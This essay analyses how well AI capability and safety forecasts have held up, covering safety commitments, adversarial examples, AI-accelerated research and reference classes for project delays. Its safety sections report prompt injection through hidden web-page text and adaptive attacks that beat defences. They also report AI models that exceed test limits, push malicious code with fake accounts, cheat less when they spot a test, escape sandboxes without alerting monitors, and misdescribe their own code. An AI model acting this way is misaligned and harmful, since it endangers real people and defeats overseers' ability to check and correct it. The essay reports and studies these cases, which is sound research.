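Revenue and productivity can diverge because customers pay for AI that needs supervision. Programmers, for example, pay for agents whose work they can check quickly. Revenue can therefore grow on the fast schedule even if AI that is dependable without supervision arrives on the slow one. Patel's remark is closer to the truth if "useful" means "useful without supervision". It is wrong about tools for people who can check the results, and METR's November estimate suggests that such tools are now useful to some AI developers.

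### Vague milestones and remembered misses

Many forecasts of AI are too vague to score. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a term its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described in an essay. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it would be better if it were more precise and came with intermediate predictions that people could check sooner. The post also says the prediction is unlikely to come true. The vagueness matters because today's models are so uneven. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on very hard mathematics, yet it also reported blank answers as a research finding. With results this mixed, people could disagree about whether powerful AI had arrived on time.

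A company can also remove a milestone before anyone reaches it. OpenAI used to rate its models' ability to persuade people as a low, medium, high or critical risk. The AI Digest respondents gave a 40% chance that this rating would rise from medium to high in 2025, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April, so nobody could score the forecast. The company's ratings rose in the other three areas. Respondents had given this a 60% chance for hacking and 65% for models acting on their own, but only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts much help with such weapons.

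People remember forecasts selectively, too. In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later writers commonly exaggerate it. After 1973, few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Simon's twenty-year forecast is famous because it failed so badly, and it is poor evidence of what most researchers expected, even in 1965. Enthusiasts who cite only the Olympiad are also being selective.

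Forecasting contests reduce this problem because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers, but they don't remove it for questions about when something will happen. Suppose forecasters expect ten milestones to arrive in 2030. If three arrive by the end of 2026, those three forecasts were too late. None can be proved too early until 2030 ends, even if the other seven milestones take until 2040. The Olympiad result comes from a question about timing, so it may make forecasters look more cautious than they will in the end. The MATH result is stronger evidence because the forecasters predicted a score on a fixed date and could have been wrong in either direction.

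Accuracy on short-term questions is not yet a guide to whose long-term forecasts to trust. Among the 2022 forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy so far and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. More of their forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which relies on his judgment instead of a definition of the term. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

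## Have AI safety goals slipped too?

Few people have set dates for AI safety goals, so there are far fewer to score than there are capability forecasts. The seven goals below come from AI companies, their leaders and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Their makers met two and at least partly missed three. The other two are not yet due, although OpenAI has dissolved the team responsible for one of them.

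| Date set | Goal | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, forecasts that false statements by language models will be "largely eliminated" | 2025 | Missed, though models invent fewer facts |
| July 2023 | OpenAI's Superalignment team aims to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, using a fifth of the computing power the company has secured | July 2027 | Still open, but OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 |
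| September 2023 | Anthropic undertakes to have stronger safeguards ready before it releases a model that substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse | Before release | Kept in May 2025 |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks | February 2025 | Most published one in time, several did not |
| February 2025 | xAI promises to revise its draft framework | May 2025 | Published in August 2025 |
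| April 2025 | Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most problems in a model reliably | 2027 | Still open |
| August 2026 | AISI promises three security changes | Before it resumes its riskiest tests | Kept by 1 October 2026 |

Seven cases can't establish how often safety goals slip. Nobody keeps a complete list, and broken promises attract more attention than kept ones.

After AI agents acted against real people during one of its hacking tests, AISI paused its highest-risk tests and promised to tighten controls on internet access, monitor tests as they ran and reconsider their design. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had made all three changes and could resume most testing, with further work to come. Anthropic likewise had its stronger safeguards running when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had shortly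 before narrowed the range of insiders its security standard had to stop.

Both organisations promised specific measures that they could install themselves, and both made the tests or the release conditional on those measures instead of setting a date. If the work had run late, the tests or the release should have waited. xAI also controlled its task but set a date for it. It allowed three months and took just over six, an overrun ratio of about 2.1.

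A company can also change a commitment before anyone can check whether it was met. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to the dates its risk reports cover. The new thresholds aren't necessarily weaker, but to judge whether a company kept a commitment, outsiders need the version in force when the company made it.

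Suleyman didn't define what would count as success, so it is hard to say how badly his forecast failed. Mollick's remark that invented facts are no longer the main weakness of the newest models counts in Suleyman's favour. However, models still make false statements about their own work, and some are hard to spot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) looked closely at some of that model's programs and found that the model's descriptions of them gave slightly different numbers from the code. The differences changed what the programs did.

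### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then use vast computing power to have it work on aligning superintelligence. The team set itself a target of four years. In the announcement, OpenAI called the goal ambitious and acknowledged that the team might not succeed.

OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that compute. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into the four-year plan.

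Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised computing power would have become a smaller share of the company's total as it secured more. The promise covered only a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the total doubled every year, the promised amount would have been 2.5% of it by July 2026, when the models needing alignment were far more capable.

The idea of an automated alignment researcher outlived the team. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear):

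1. The agent reads the literature and proposes a training method.
2. It trains a model with that method for about 30 minutes on one chip.
3. It measures the result on public safety benchmarks, checks that the model has kept its general ability, and tries to improve the method.

The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. They also worked on tests the agents had not trained for, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is progress towards the Superalignment plan, made within its original four years by people at another company. But the study covered failures that benchmarks could already measure. To align superintelligence, an automated researcher would also have to solve problems where people can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

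The Superalignment case is poor evidence about whether four years was long enough, because nobody carried out the plan with the promised resources. OpenAI does still pay for alignment work, including a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that AISI created.

### Interpretability by 2027

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic aimed to reach the point by 2027 where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". Among the recent successes he cited, researchers had found more than 30 million features, patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized Claude model. They had also traced some of the steps by which a model gets from "the state containing Dallas" to Texas and then to Austin. In one exercise, a team planted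 a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools.

Amodei also thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be 3% at most. In the same essay, he made a separate, more cautious forecast. He would "bet strongly" that within 5–10 years, or by 2030 to 2035, interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI, like an MRI scan. He also wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his own dates, the full diagnostic tool could arrive three to nine years after the systems that most need it. Anyone judging whether Anthropic met its 2027 target should use the smaller goal.

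Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding how models work. It has since switched to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The change seems to postpone a full understanding of models, but it may bring the 2027 goal closer, because Anthropic's team now works directly on catching bad behaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning.

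Nobody can yet tell whether Anthropic is on schedule to detect "most model problems", because there is no agreed list of those problems. If auditors planted 100 faults in a set of models and interpretability tools found 80, the tools would have found most of the planted faults. But natural faults may be harder to find, and auditors can't count the ones they miss. Anthropic's researchers reported in January 2026 that audits before release can catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. A model that hid its intentions would be harder to catch.

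### Thirteen years of adversarial examples

Some safety problems are exactly defined, and one of the best known of these is still unsolved. In 2013 Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, and his colleagues found that changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it. Researchers call such images adversarial examples.

Invisible changes to a photograph can have a large effect on a classifier's score. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a slight change to any one of them raises or lowers the classifier's score for "panda" by 0.0001. If all the numbers change at random, the effects mostly cancel out, and the score typically shifts by about 0.04. An attacker who can calculate which way to move each number can make all the changes push the score in the same direction, shifting it by 15.

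The standard goal is for the classifier to give the right answer however an attacker changes the image, as long as no pixel value changes by more than a set limit. The most dependable general method, adversarial training, generates such altered images during training and teaches the classifier to answer correctly on them. This makes classifiers much harder to fool, but they still do considerably worse under attack than on ordinary images, and attackers can use kinds of change that the training left out. Other methods prove that no change below a certain size can alter the answer for a particular image, but that size is usually very small.

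Many other defences seemed to work until someone attacked them properly. Attack programs usually work out how to alter an image by measuring how small changes affect the classifier's score. If a defence first rounds off the pixel values, most small changes have no effect, so the attack fails. The developer then concludes that the classifier is safe, though all its weak points remain. An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation, use that to work out how to alter the image, and then use the altered image against the real classifier.

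Researchers call this adaptive testing, because the attacker studies the defence and designs the attack around it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) applied it to nine new defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on hiding the direction in some such way, and the researchers broke six completely and the seventh partly. The original developers had mostly reported honest results, but they had tested against attacks that were too weak.

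### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

AI agents have a similar weakness. Suppose the travel assistant opens a hotel's web page to compare prices, and someone has added a line in white text on a white background telling it to send the customer's passport number to another address. A person would not see the line. The assistant's model receives the customer's request and the page's contents as one stream of text, and it may follow the hidden instruction. This attack is called prompt injection, and people have been warning about it since 2022.

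Developers have trained models to ignore such instructions and have added filters that scan incoming text. Suppose a filter catches 99% of attacks, which is two nines of reliability. The usual arithmetic of nines assumes that failures occur by chance, but an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until one version works. If each version has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the attacker has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. The attacker can then put that version on every hotel page.

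The early claims of success were wrong for the same reason as those for image classifiers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safety rules). Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

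Defences that take more effort to break are still worth having, because they discourage casual attackers. According to the UK government's announcement of AISI's first report on AI trends, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's rules in general, rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried, and several hours of work would not deter a criminal group willing to spend a month on it.

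The most dependable protection against hidden instructions is to restrict what the assistant can do, because this limits the damage even if the model doesn't recognise them. The travel company can stop the assistant from sending passport data anywhere after it has read an outside web page, or require the customer to approve every payment. These restrictions also prevent some useful work, and an assistant that needs approval for everything can't work unattended.

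### Training that passes the test and fails elsewhere

Alignment training can make a model look safer than it is, even when nobody is attacking it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of Anthropic's tests. The models then did much better on that test, but no better in separate audits of other situations. The researchers consider this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. For example, if training cut a model's rate of misbehaviour from 20% to 1% in situations like the test but left it at 20% everywhere else, a developer who looked only at the test would think the problem was nearly solved.

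The same researchers found methods whose benefits did carry over. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why) and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. Both improved the models' behaviour even though they did not resemble the test. Training a model to advise people facing dilemmas also reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

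Seven months later Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found, because some methods can transfer well while many do not. Lindsey's judgement covers more of Anthropic's training, but Kutasov and colleagues ran controlled experiments, so they can say which method did better. The results of Chen and colleagues also suggest that alignment training can transfer, since their best methods passed audits of a kind the agents had not trained for. All three pieces of work were done at or sponsored by one company, so they can't settle how well alignment training transfers elsewhere.

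### Models that suspect a test

An audit in new situations works only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use, but recent models often identify a situation as a possible test. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an early example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment, the model appeared 0% misaligned, but Anthropic's interpretability team found that it had learned to recognise the tests. The finding exposed a flaw in the tests, but it was also a success for interpretability and the kind of detection that the 2027 goal calls for.

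A judge model examined readings of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during audits and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 32–36% in recent models. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic published this figure without estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

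A rough limit is possible with some strong assumptions. Suppose the audits find misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, and awareness completely prevents it in a share s of them. If the situations are otherwise alike, the rate without awareness is

true rate = 1% ÷ (1 − s)

With s at 43%, the true rate is about 1.8%, which is bad but not alarming. If s were 96%, the true rate would be 25%. The 96% comes from an AISI test, reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in which the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, though considering the possibility is much weaker than acting on it. The situations probably differ too, since a very tempting opportunity to misbehave is easier to recognise as a test. The error would then be larger than the formula suggests.

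peralice measured the effect directly in one environment designed to tempt models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line at the start explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 therefore cheated less than its predecessor even without the line, but much of its good behaviour in an obvious test might disappear in real work. This was a couple of days' research on a single change of wording, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

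Awareness can also make a model behave worse. In the hacking test that led to AISI's security changes, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm followed.

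In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even if the model wrote that nothing was real. This is sensible, because an agent that can convince itself that a real person is simulated could also do so in deployment.

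Newer models behaved better in this situation. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If two organisations that studied the same incident closely can't agree on why behaviour improved, a company can't claim to have met an alignment goal based on such a result alone.

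### Late work or an undefined finish?

Some safety goals slip for the same reasons as other projects. OpenAI did not give Superalignment the resources it had promised, and xAI took twice as long as planned to finish a document. Suleyman was running a chatbot company when he forecast that chatbots would soon stop making things up, so optimism or salesmanship could explain the date he gave.

Other goals are hard to score because the people who set them did not define success. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Part of the difficulty is that success depends on which model is being assessed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Someone who shares his view could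 reasonably report that alignment is nearly done for current models but has barely begun for the future models that matter most.

Adversarial examples are evidence that vague goals don't explain every delay in AI safety. Researchers had a precise goal, public tests to measure progress and good reason to publish a solution, but after 13 years they still have only partial solutions. The clear definition did help, because others could use it to expose false successes within months.

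Safety work also differs from construction in that finished parts can stop working. Developers currently catch much misbehaviour by having one AI system read another's actions and written reasoning. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, described how this oversight could degrade. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

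One of those properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. AISI tested whether models could escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The tested version had its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

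Monitoring therefore still works against many attempts, but a team that had declared it good enough in 2025 would have to test it again and perhaps replace it. A new model can undo part of the earlier safety work, whereas a bridge's finished piers stay up while builders work on the deck. A safety team can complete every task on its original schedule and still not be ready, which the overrun ratio misses because it assumes a fixed end point.

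## Is there a usable reference class for an AI milestone?

No single class of past projects is a reliable guide to AI milestones. Large IT projects are the best default comparison for ordinary delays, but they would have misled anyone forecasting AlphaFold or driverless taxis. A forecaster can usually learn more from how serious a system's errors would be, how easily someone could spot them, and who else has to act before the system can be used.

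### One project, many classes

Suppose a company has demonstrated an AI travel assistant and expects it to work unattended in 24 months. The assistant is a software project, an AI product and a payment service, and it depends on technology that nobody has yet proved in ordinary use. Each description puts it in a different reference class with a different record of delays.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both could be true, and an Englishman with tuberculosis, who belongs to both groups, couldn't tell from either figure whether to go.

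Records of Englishmen with tuberculosis would answer his question, if there were enough of them. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) describes the same difficulty in business forecasting, where a class of extremely similar cases may be too small to be informative. If a new project is like n completed ones, the chance that it will run later than all of them is 1 in n + 1. That chance is 1% with 99 comparable projects but one in three with only two, so the worst of two cases is a poor guide to how late a new project could run.

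Forecasters can also pick whichever reference class supports the conclusion they want. A company raising money can compare its product with AlphaFold, while a sceptic can compare it with fusion power. Flyvbjerg and his collaborators acknowledge in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) that choosing the class involves "both art and science".

### Planners exaggerate how unusual their projects are

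Flyvbjerg has heard many planners say that their project is too new for any record to apply, and an AI company might say the same of its product. He calls the tendency to see one's own project as unique "uniqueness bias". *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 219 IT projects, in which the more unique managers thought their project was, the worse it tended to perform.

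Harder projects may both feel more unusual and go worse, so this correlation doesn't prove that the belief does any damage. For *The Uniqueness Trap* (2025), the researchers therefore also checked whether the belief was true. They took the 59 projects whose managers had scored them at least 7 out of 10 for uniqueness and searched for precedents among 6,219 others. Every one had a similar predecessor in the same organisation or industry. The researchers had to decide what counted as similar, though, and finding a match among thousands of projects is easier than showing that the match predicts anything.

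*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) suggests that managers confuse what is new to them with what is new to everyone. A city's first tram is new to the city, but hundreds of other cities have built one. Similarly, an AI company may never have connected its software to an airline's booking system, but other software companies have been doing this for decades.

Projects can also be comparable without looking alike. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) argues that statistical similarity is enough for a statistical prediction. But nobody has collected data on enough AI overruns to know which other projects have similar ones.

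### Five candidates

The table applies five possible classes to the travel company's 24-month forecast.

| Reference class | Cases with usable dates | Likeness to a new AI product | Delay | 24 months becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large IT projects | More than 1,000 | Similar work, but mostly proven technology | 24% typical, 37% average | 30–33 months |
| Weapons programmes begun with immature technology | A few dozen | Unproven technology, but one customer and physical production | 13%, with many programmes unfinished | 27 months or more |
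| Self-driving | A handful of companies | Similar technology, but errors can kill | 60% for Brin's forecast, 300% for Musk's | 38 months to 8 years |
| Earlier AI products | No systematic list | Closest | No figure | Unknown |
| Ambitious research programmes | A few famous cases | Similar uncertainty, but very different goals | From 17% early to never finished | 20 months to never |

IT projects have the largest sample, and much of the work is the same as in deploying an AI system. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues compared IT projects with 22 other types of project and found that IT had a higher cost risk than any of them, mainly because of its extreme overruns. A forecaster who mixed software with roads and buildings to get a bigger sample would underestimate that risk. Even on their own, IT projects probably understate how long it takes to make an unreliable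 model dependable, because most of them install technology that already works.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, considers a weapons technology mature once someone has shown that it works in its intended environment. By that standard, an AI model that has succeeded only in demonstrations and benchmarks is immature.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) assessed 54 weapons programmes, of which only 15% had begun development with all their technologies mature. In that 15%, development costs had risen by 9% on average and schedules had slipped by 7 months, compared with 41% and 13 months in programmes that began with immature technology. Two years later, GAO again found a large difference in cost growth, with 2.6% for programmes that began with mature technology and 32.3% for those that did not.

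The difference in delay looks much smaller as a percentage, because the programmes with immature technology had longer schedules to begin with. Their thirteen-month delay was a 13% increase, and the other group's seven-month delay was a 9% increase. Both percentages are probably too low, because GAO compared original dates with the latest estimates and many of the programmes had years left in which to slip further. In the same report, GAO found an average delay of about 20% across 26 programmes. That is higher than either group's figure, so it must have used different programmes or weighted them differently.

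Programmes with no date for entering service don't appear in such averages. One was the Airborne Laser, a Boeing 747 that was supposed to shoot down missiles. In 2005 only one of its seven critical technologies was fully mature, and GAO listed that date as still to be determined. The aircraft destroyed a missile in a 2010 demonstration, but the government cancelled the programme soon afterwards, before it entered service.

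The current figures still have this problem. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), major programmes now expect to take just over 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, but that average omits six programmes that have not set a new date. Three others had ended or were about to end after five, seven and 13 years. The longest-running of these was OCX, a largely software-based system for controlling GPS satellites, which had cost more than $7 billion. The Pentagon also has a fast track meant to take at most five years, and 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology.

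AI companies can release a new version of their software in a day, and they don't have to build a factory or satisfy a single customer's fixed requirements, so there is no good reason to apply the 13% to them. The comparison between mature and immature technology is more useful because both groups had the same customer and rules. It suggests that a company should be least confident in its budget and dates when its model has not yet worked in the field.

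Self-driving technology is close to that of other AI products, but it makes a limited reference class because only a few companies have run driverless services and a car's mistakes can kill people. A forecaster who applied the overrun in Musk's self-driving forecasts to a translation program would expect far too long a delay.

The best reference class ought to be earlier AI products, such as neural translation, medical alerts and the expert systems of the 1980s, which followed rules taken from human specialists. Muehlhauser found that the second big wave of AI hype, in the early 1980s, was mostly about selling expert systems and not about human-level AI. The companies selling them must have promised many delivery dates, but nobody seems to have compared those promises with the results.

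Past research programmes can support almost any conclusion, depending on which ones are chosen. Scientists planned to sequence the human genome in 15 years and finished in about 12 and a half. Kennedy promised a Moon landing by the end of the 1960s, and NASA achieved it five months before the deadline. In 1958 the physicist John Cockcroft predicted commercial fusion power within two decades, but 68 years later nobody has sold any.

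Japan's Fifth Generation project is harder to score. The government launched it in 1982 as a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language. The researchers built working parallel computers, but not the conversational machines they had planned. The project ran for roughly the intended time, so a database that recorded only start and end dates would show it as on time. Its researchers also lacked the kind of established knowledge that physics gave the Apollo engineers, and an AI developer may not know in advance whether such knowledge is missing.

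Of the five, large IT projects are the most defensible starting point. Using them means adding between a quarter and two-fifths to a company's forecast. This corrects only for ordinary lateness and doesn't distinguish a product that people can use the next day from one that will need ten years of testing.

### Sorting by features

Five features of a product explain much of the difference between the AI cases: how serious an error is, how easily someone can check the output, whether a person reviews it, how open the environment is, and how many outside parties have to act. Here they are for three products.

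| Feature | Computer-checked proof | Coding assistant | Unattended payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Wasted computing time | Usually some repair work | Lost money, which may be unrecoverable |
| Ease of checking | A program checks every step | Tests and reading catch many errors | Customers may notice only on their next statement |
| Human reviewer | Needed only for the theorem's statement | A programmer, before the change takes effect | None |
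| Environment | Fixed rules of logic | One organisation's code | Any website, including a fraudster's |
| Outside parties | Almost none | The user's employer | Banks, card companies, shops and regulators |
| Likely last stretch | Days or weeks | Short with review, years without | Years |

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. There was almost no delay between finding the proof and being able to rely on it, because a computer checker rejects wrong proofs. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October. A day later it was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI published both versions on 26 October.

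Lean checks only that the conclusion follows, so people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended. For a major result, this may take experts days or weeks.

The effect of checking can be calculated. If a system succeeds with probability p, and a check rejects a share c of its failures and none of its successes, then

share of accepted results that are wrong = (1 − p)(1 − c) ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

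If a system succeeds half the time and a perfect check screens its output, none of the accepted results are wrong. With a check that catches 90% of failures, 9% of accepted results are wrong, and with no check, 50% are. To get below one wrong result in 1,000, the system needs a success rate of about 99% with the 90% check and 99.9% with no check. Going from 99% to 99.9% would take another 14 to 24 months at the recent rate of growth in METR's time horizons.

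A perfect check makes even a very unreliable system dependable. A model that finds a valid proof on 1% of attempts has a 99% chance of finding one within about 460 independent attempts. If it never finds one, the mathematician using it has lost time and money but has not relied on a false theorem.

The coding assistant can start work long before it reaches 99%, because the programmer can reject bad changes and undo many of those that get through. The wait for dependable use becomes long only when a company wants to stop reviewing the assistant's work.

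The payments agent has none of these advantages. It reads pages written by strangers, some of whom will try to trick it into paying them, so the calculation above is too optimistic. The number of outside parties adds more delay. Suppose five organisations have to accept the agent, and each has an 80% chance of being ready within a year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five are ready is only 33%. An organisation can also refuse altogether, as United Airlines did when it banned bookings by AI agents.

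The sepsis alert shows that, for this method, ease of checking matters more than whether a reviewer exists. A nurse could review every alert, so a forecaster who asked only about human reviewers would have expected the last stretch before dependable use to be short. But the nurse had to check eight patients to find one real case and could not see the cases the software had missed.

Anyone who chooses features after learning how translation and driving turned out will find that the features fit. METR's November tests provide some independent support, since models kept improving at tasks a computer can mark but lagged at tasks that need judgement. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers who studied agent reliability, told MIT Technology Review that the weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, Newsroom America reports. Easy checking may therefore help both developers, who can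 train a model more intensively, and users, who can catch more of its remaining errors. A proper test would score new products on all five features before anyone knows how long they take to become dependable.

### What if AI is speeding up its own development?

The best argument against using any historical reference class is that AI now does much of the work of improving AI. If developers can fix in a month what used to take a year, forecasts based on earlier products will all predict dates that are too late. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* concedes that the outside view can miss extreme outcomes without precedent, and self-accelerating research could be one.

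The best evidence for the acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR estimates that, for well-specified tasks, progress is now roughly twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's main published measure is Anthropic's own index of benchmark results. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic may have started from an unusually slow pace, which would exaggerate its acceleration.

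METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused most of it but had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The estimate is still the most credible one available, because METR took no payment and saw data that no other outsider has described.

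The pace could increase further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI building better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Better models come from better algorithms and more training compute. Since growth in compute did not speed up, she estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

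rate of improvement in algorithms = √(research work × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling the rate of improvement takes four times as much research work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the ninefold figure to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. Some of Anthropic's staff guessed 12 in informal polls, but METR gave those polls little weight.

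Her calculation also shows why the last stretch may shrink much less than the research does. A tenfold increase in one input only doubled the overall pace, because the others did not speed up. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly argues that if half of a job is not coding, and the coding can't proceed without it, even infinitely fast coding can at most double the output.

Suppose the travel assistant's last stretch would have taken 48 months at the old pace: 24 for engineers to find and fix faults, then 12 to collect evidence from trials, and then 12 to wait for banks, insurers and regulators. If research makes the engineering twice as fast, the total falls to 36 months. If it makes the engineering ten times as fast, the total falls to about 26. It can't fall below 24, because the trials and the waiting still take that long.

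Faster research should shorten the time needed to diagnose known faults, train better models and write automatic checks. It can also shorten trials where a simulation is realistic enough to replace some real use. It does little to speed up the gathering of evidence that has to come from ordinary customers, except by making the product good enough to attract more of them. California's Public Utilities Commission took more than six months to decide on Waymo's application to carry passengers in a wider area, and it isn't clear that a better driving model would have sped up the decision. AI could help regulators and insurers read applications faster, but they would still have to agree to rely on the AI.

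Rapid progress can slow the collection of evidence. If the travel company replaces its model twice as often, each version handles half as many bookings, and the lowest error rate that an error-free record can support is twice as high. The newer model may well be safer, but the company can prove less about it unless evidence from earlier versions also applies to it.

The objection is therefore convincing for benchmark scores, proofs and other work that is easy to check, and forecasters should use only very recent trends for such work. It is much weaker for the payments agent. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and does not know how far that progress carries over to less-defined work, and banks and regulators have not sped up because of Anthropic's research.

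### The dataset that nobody has

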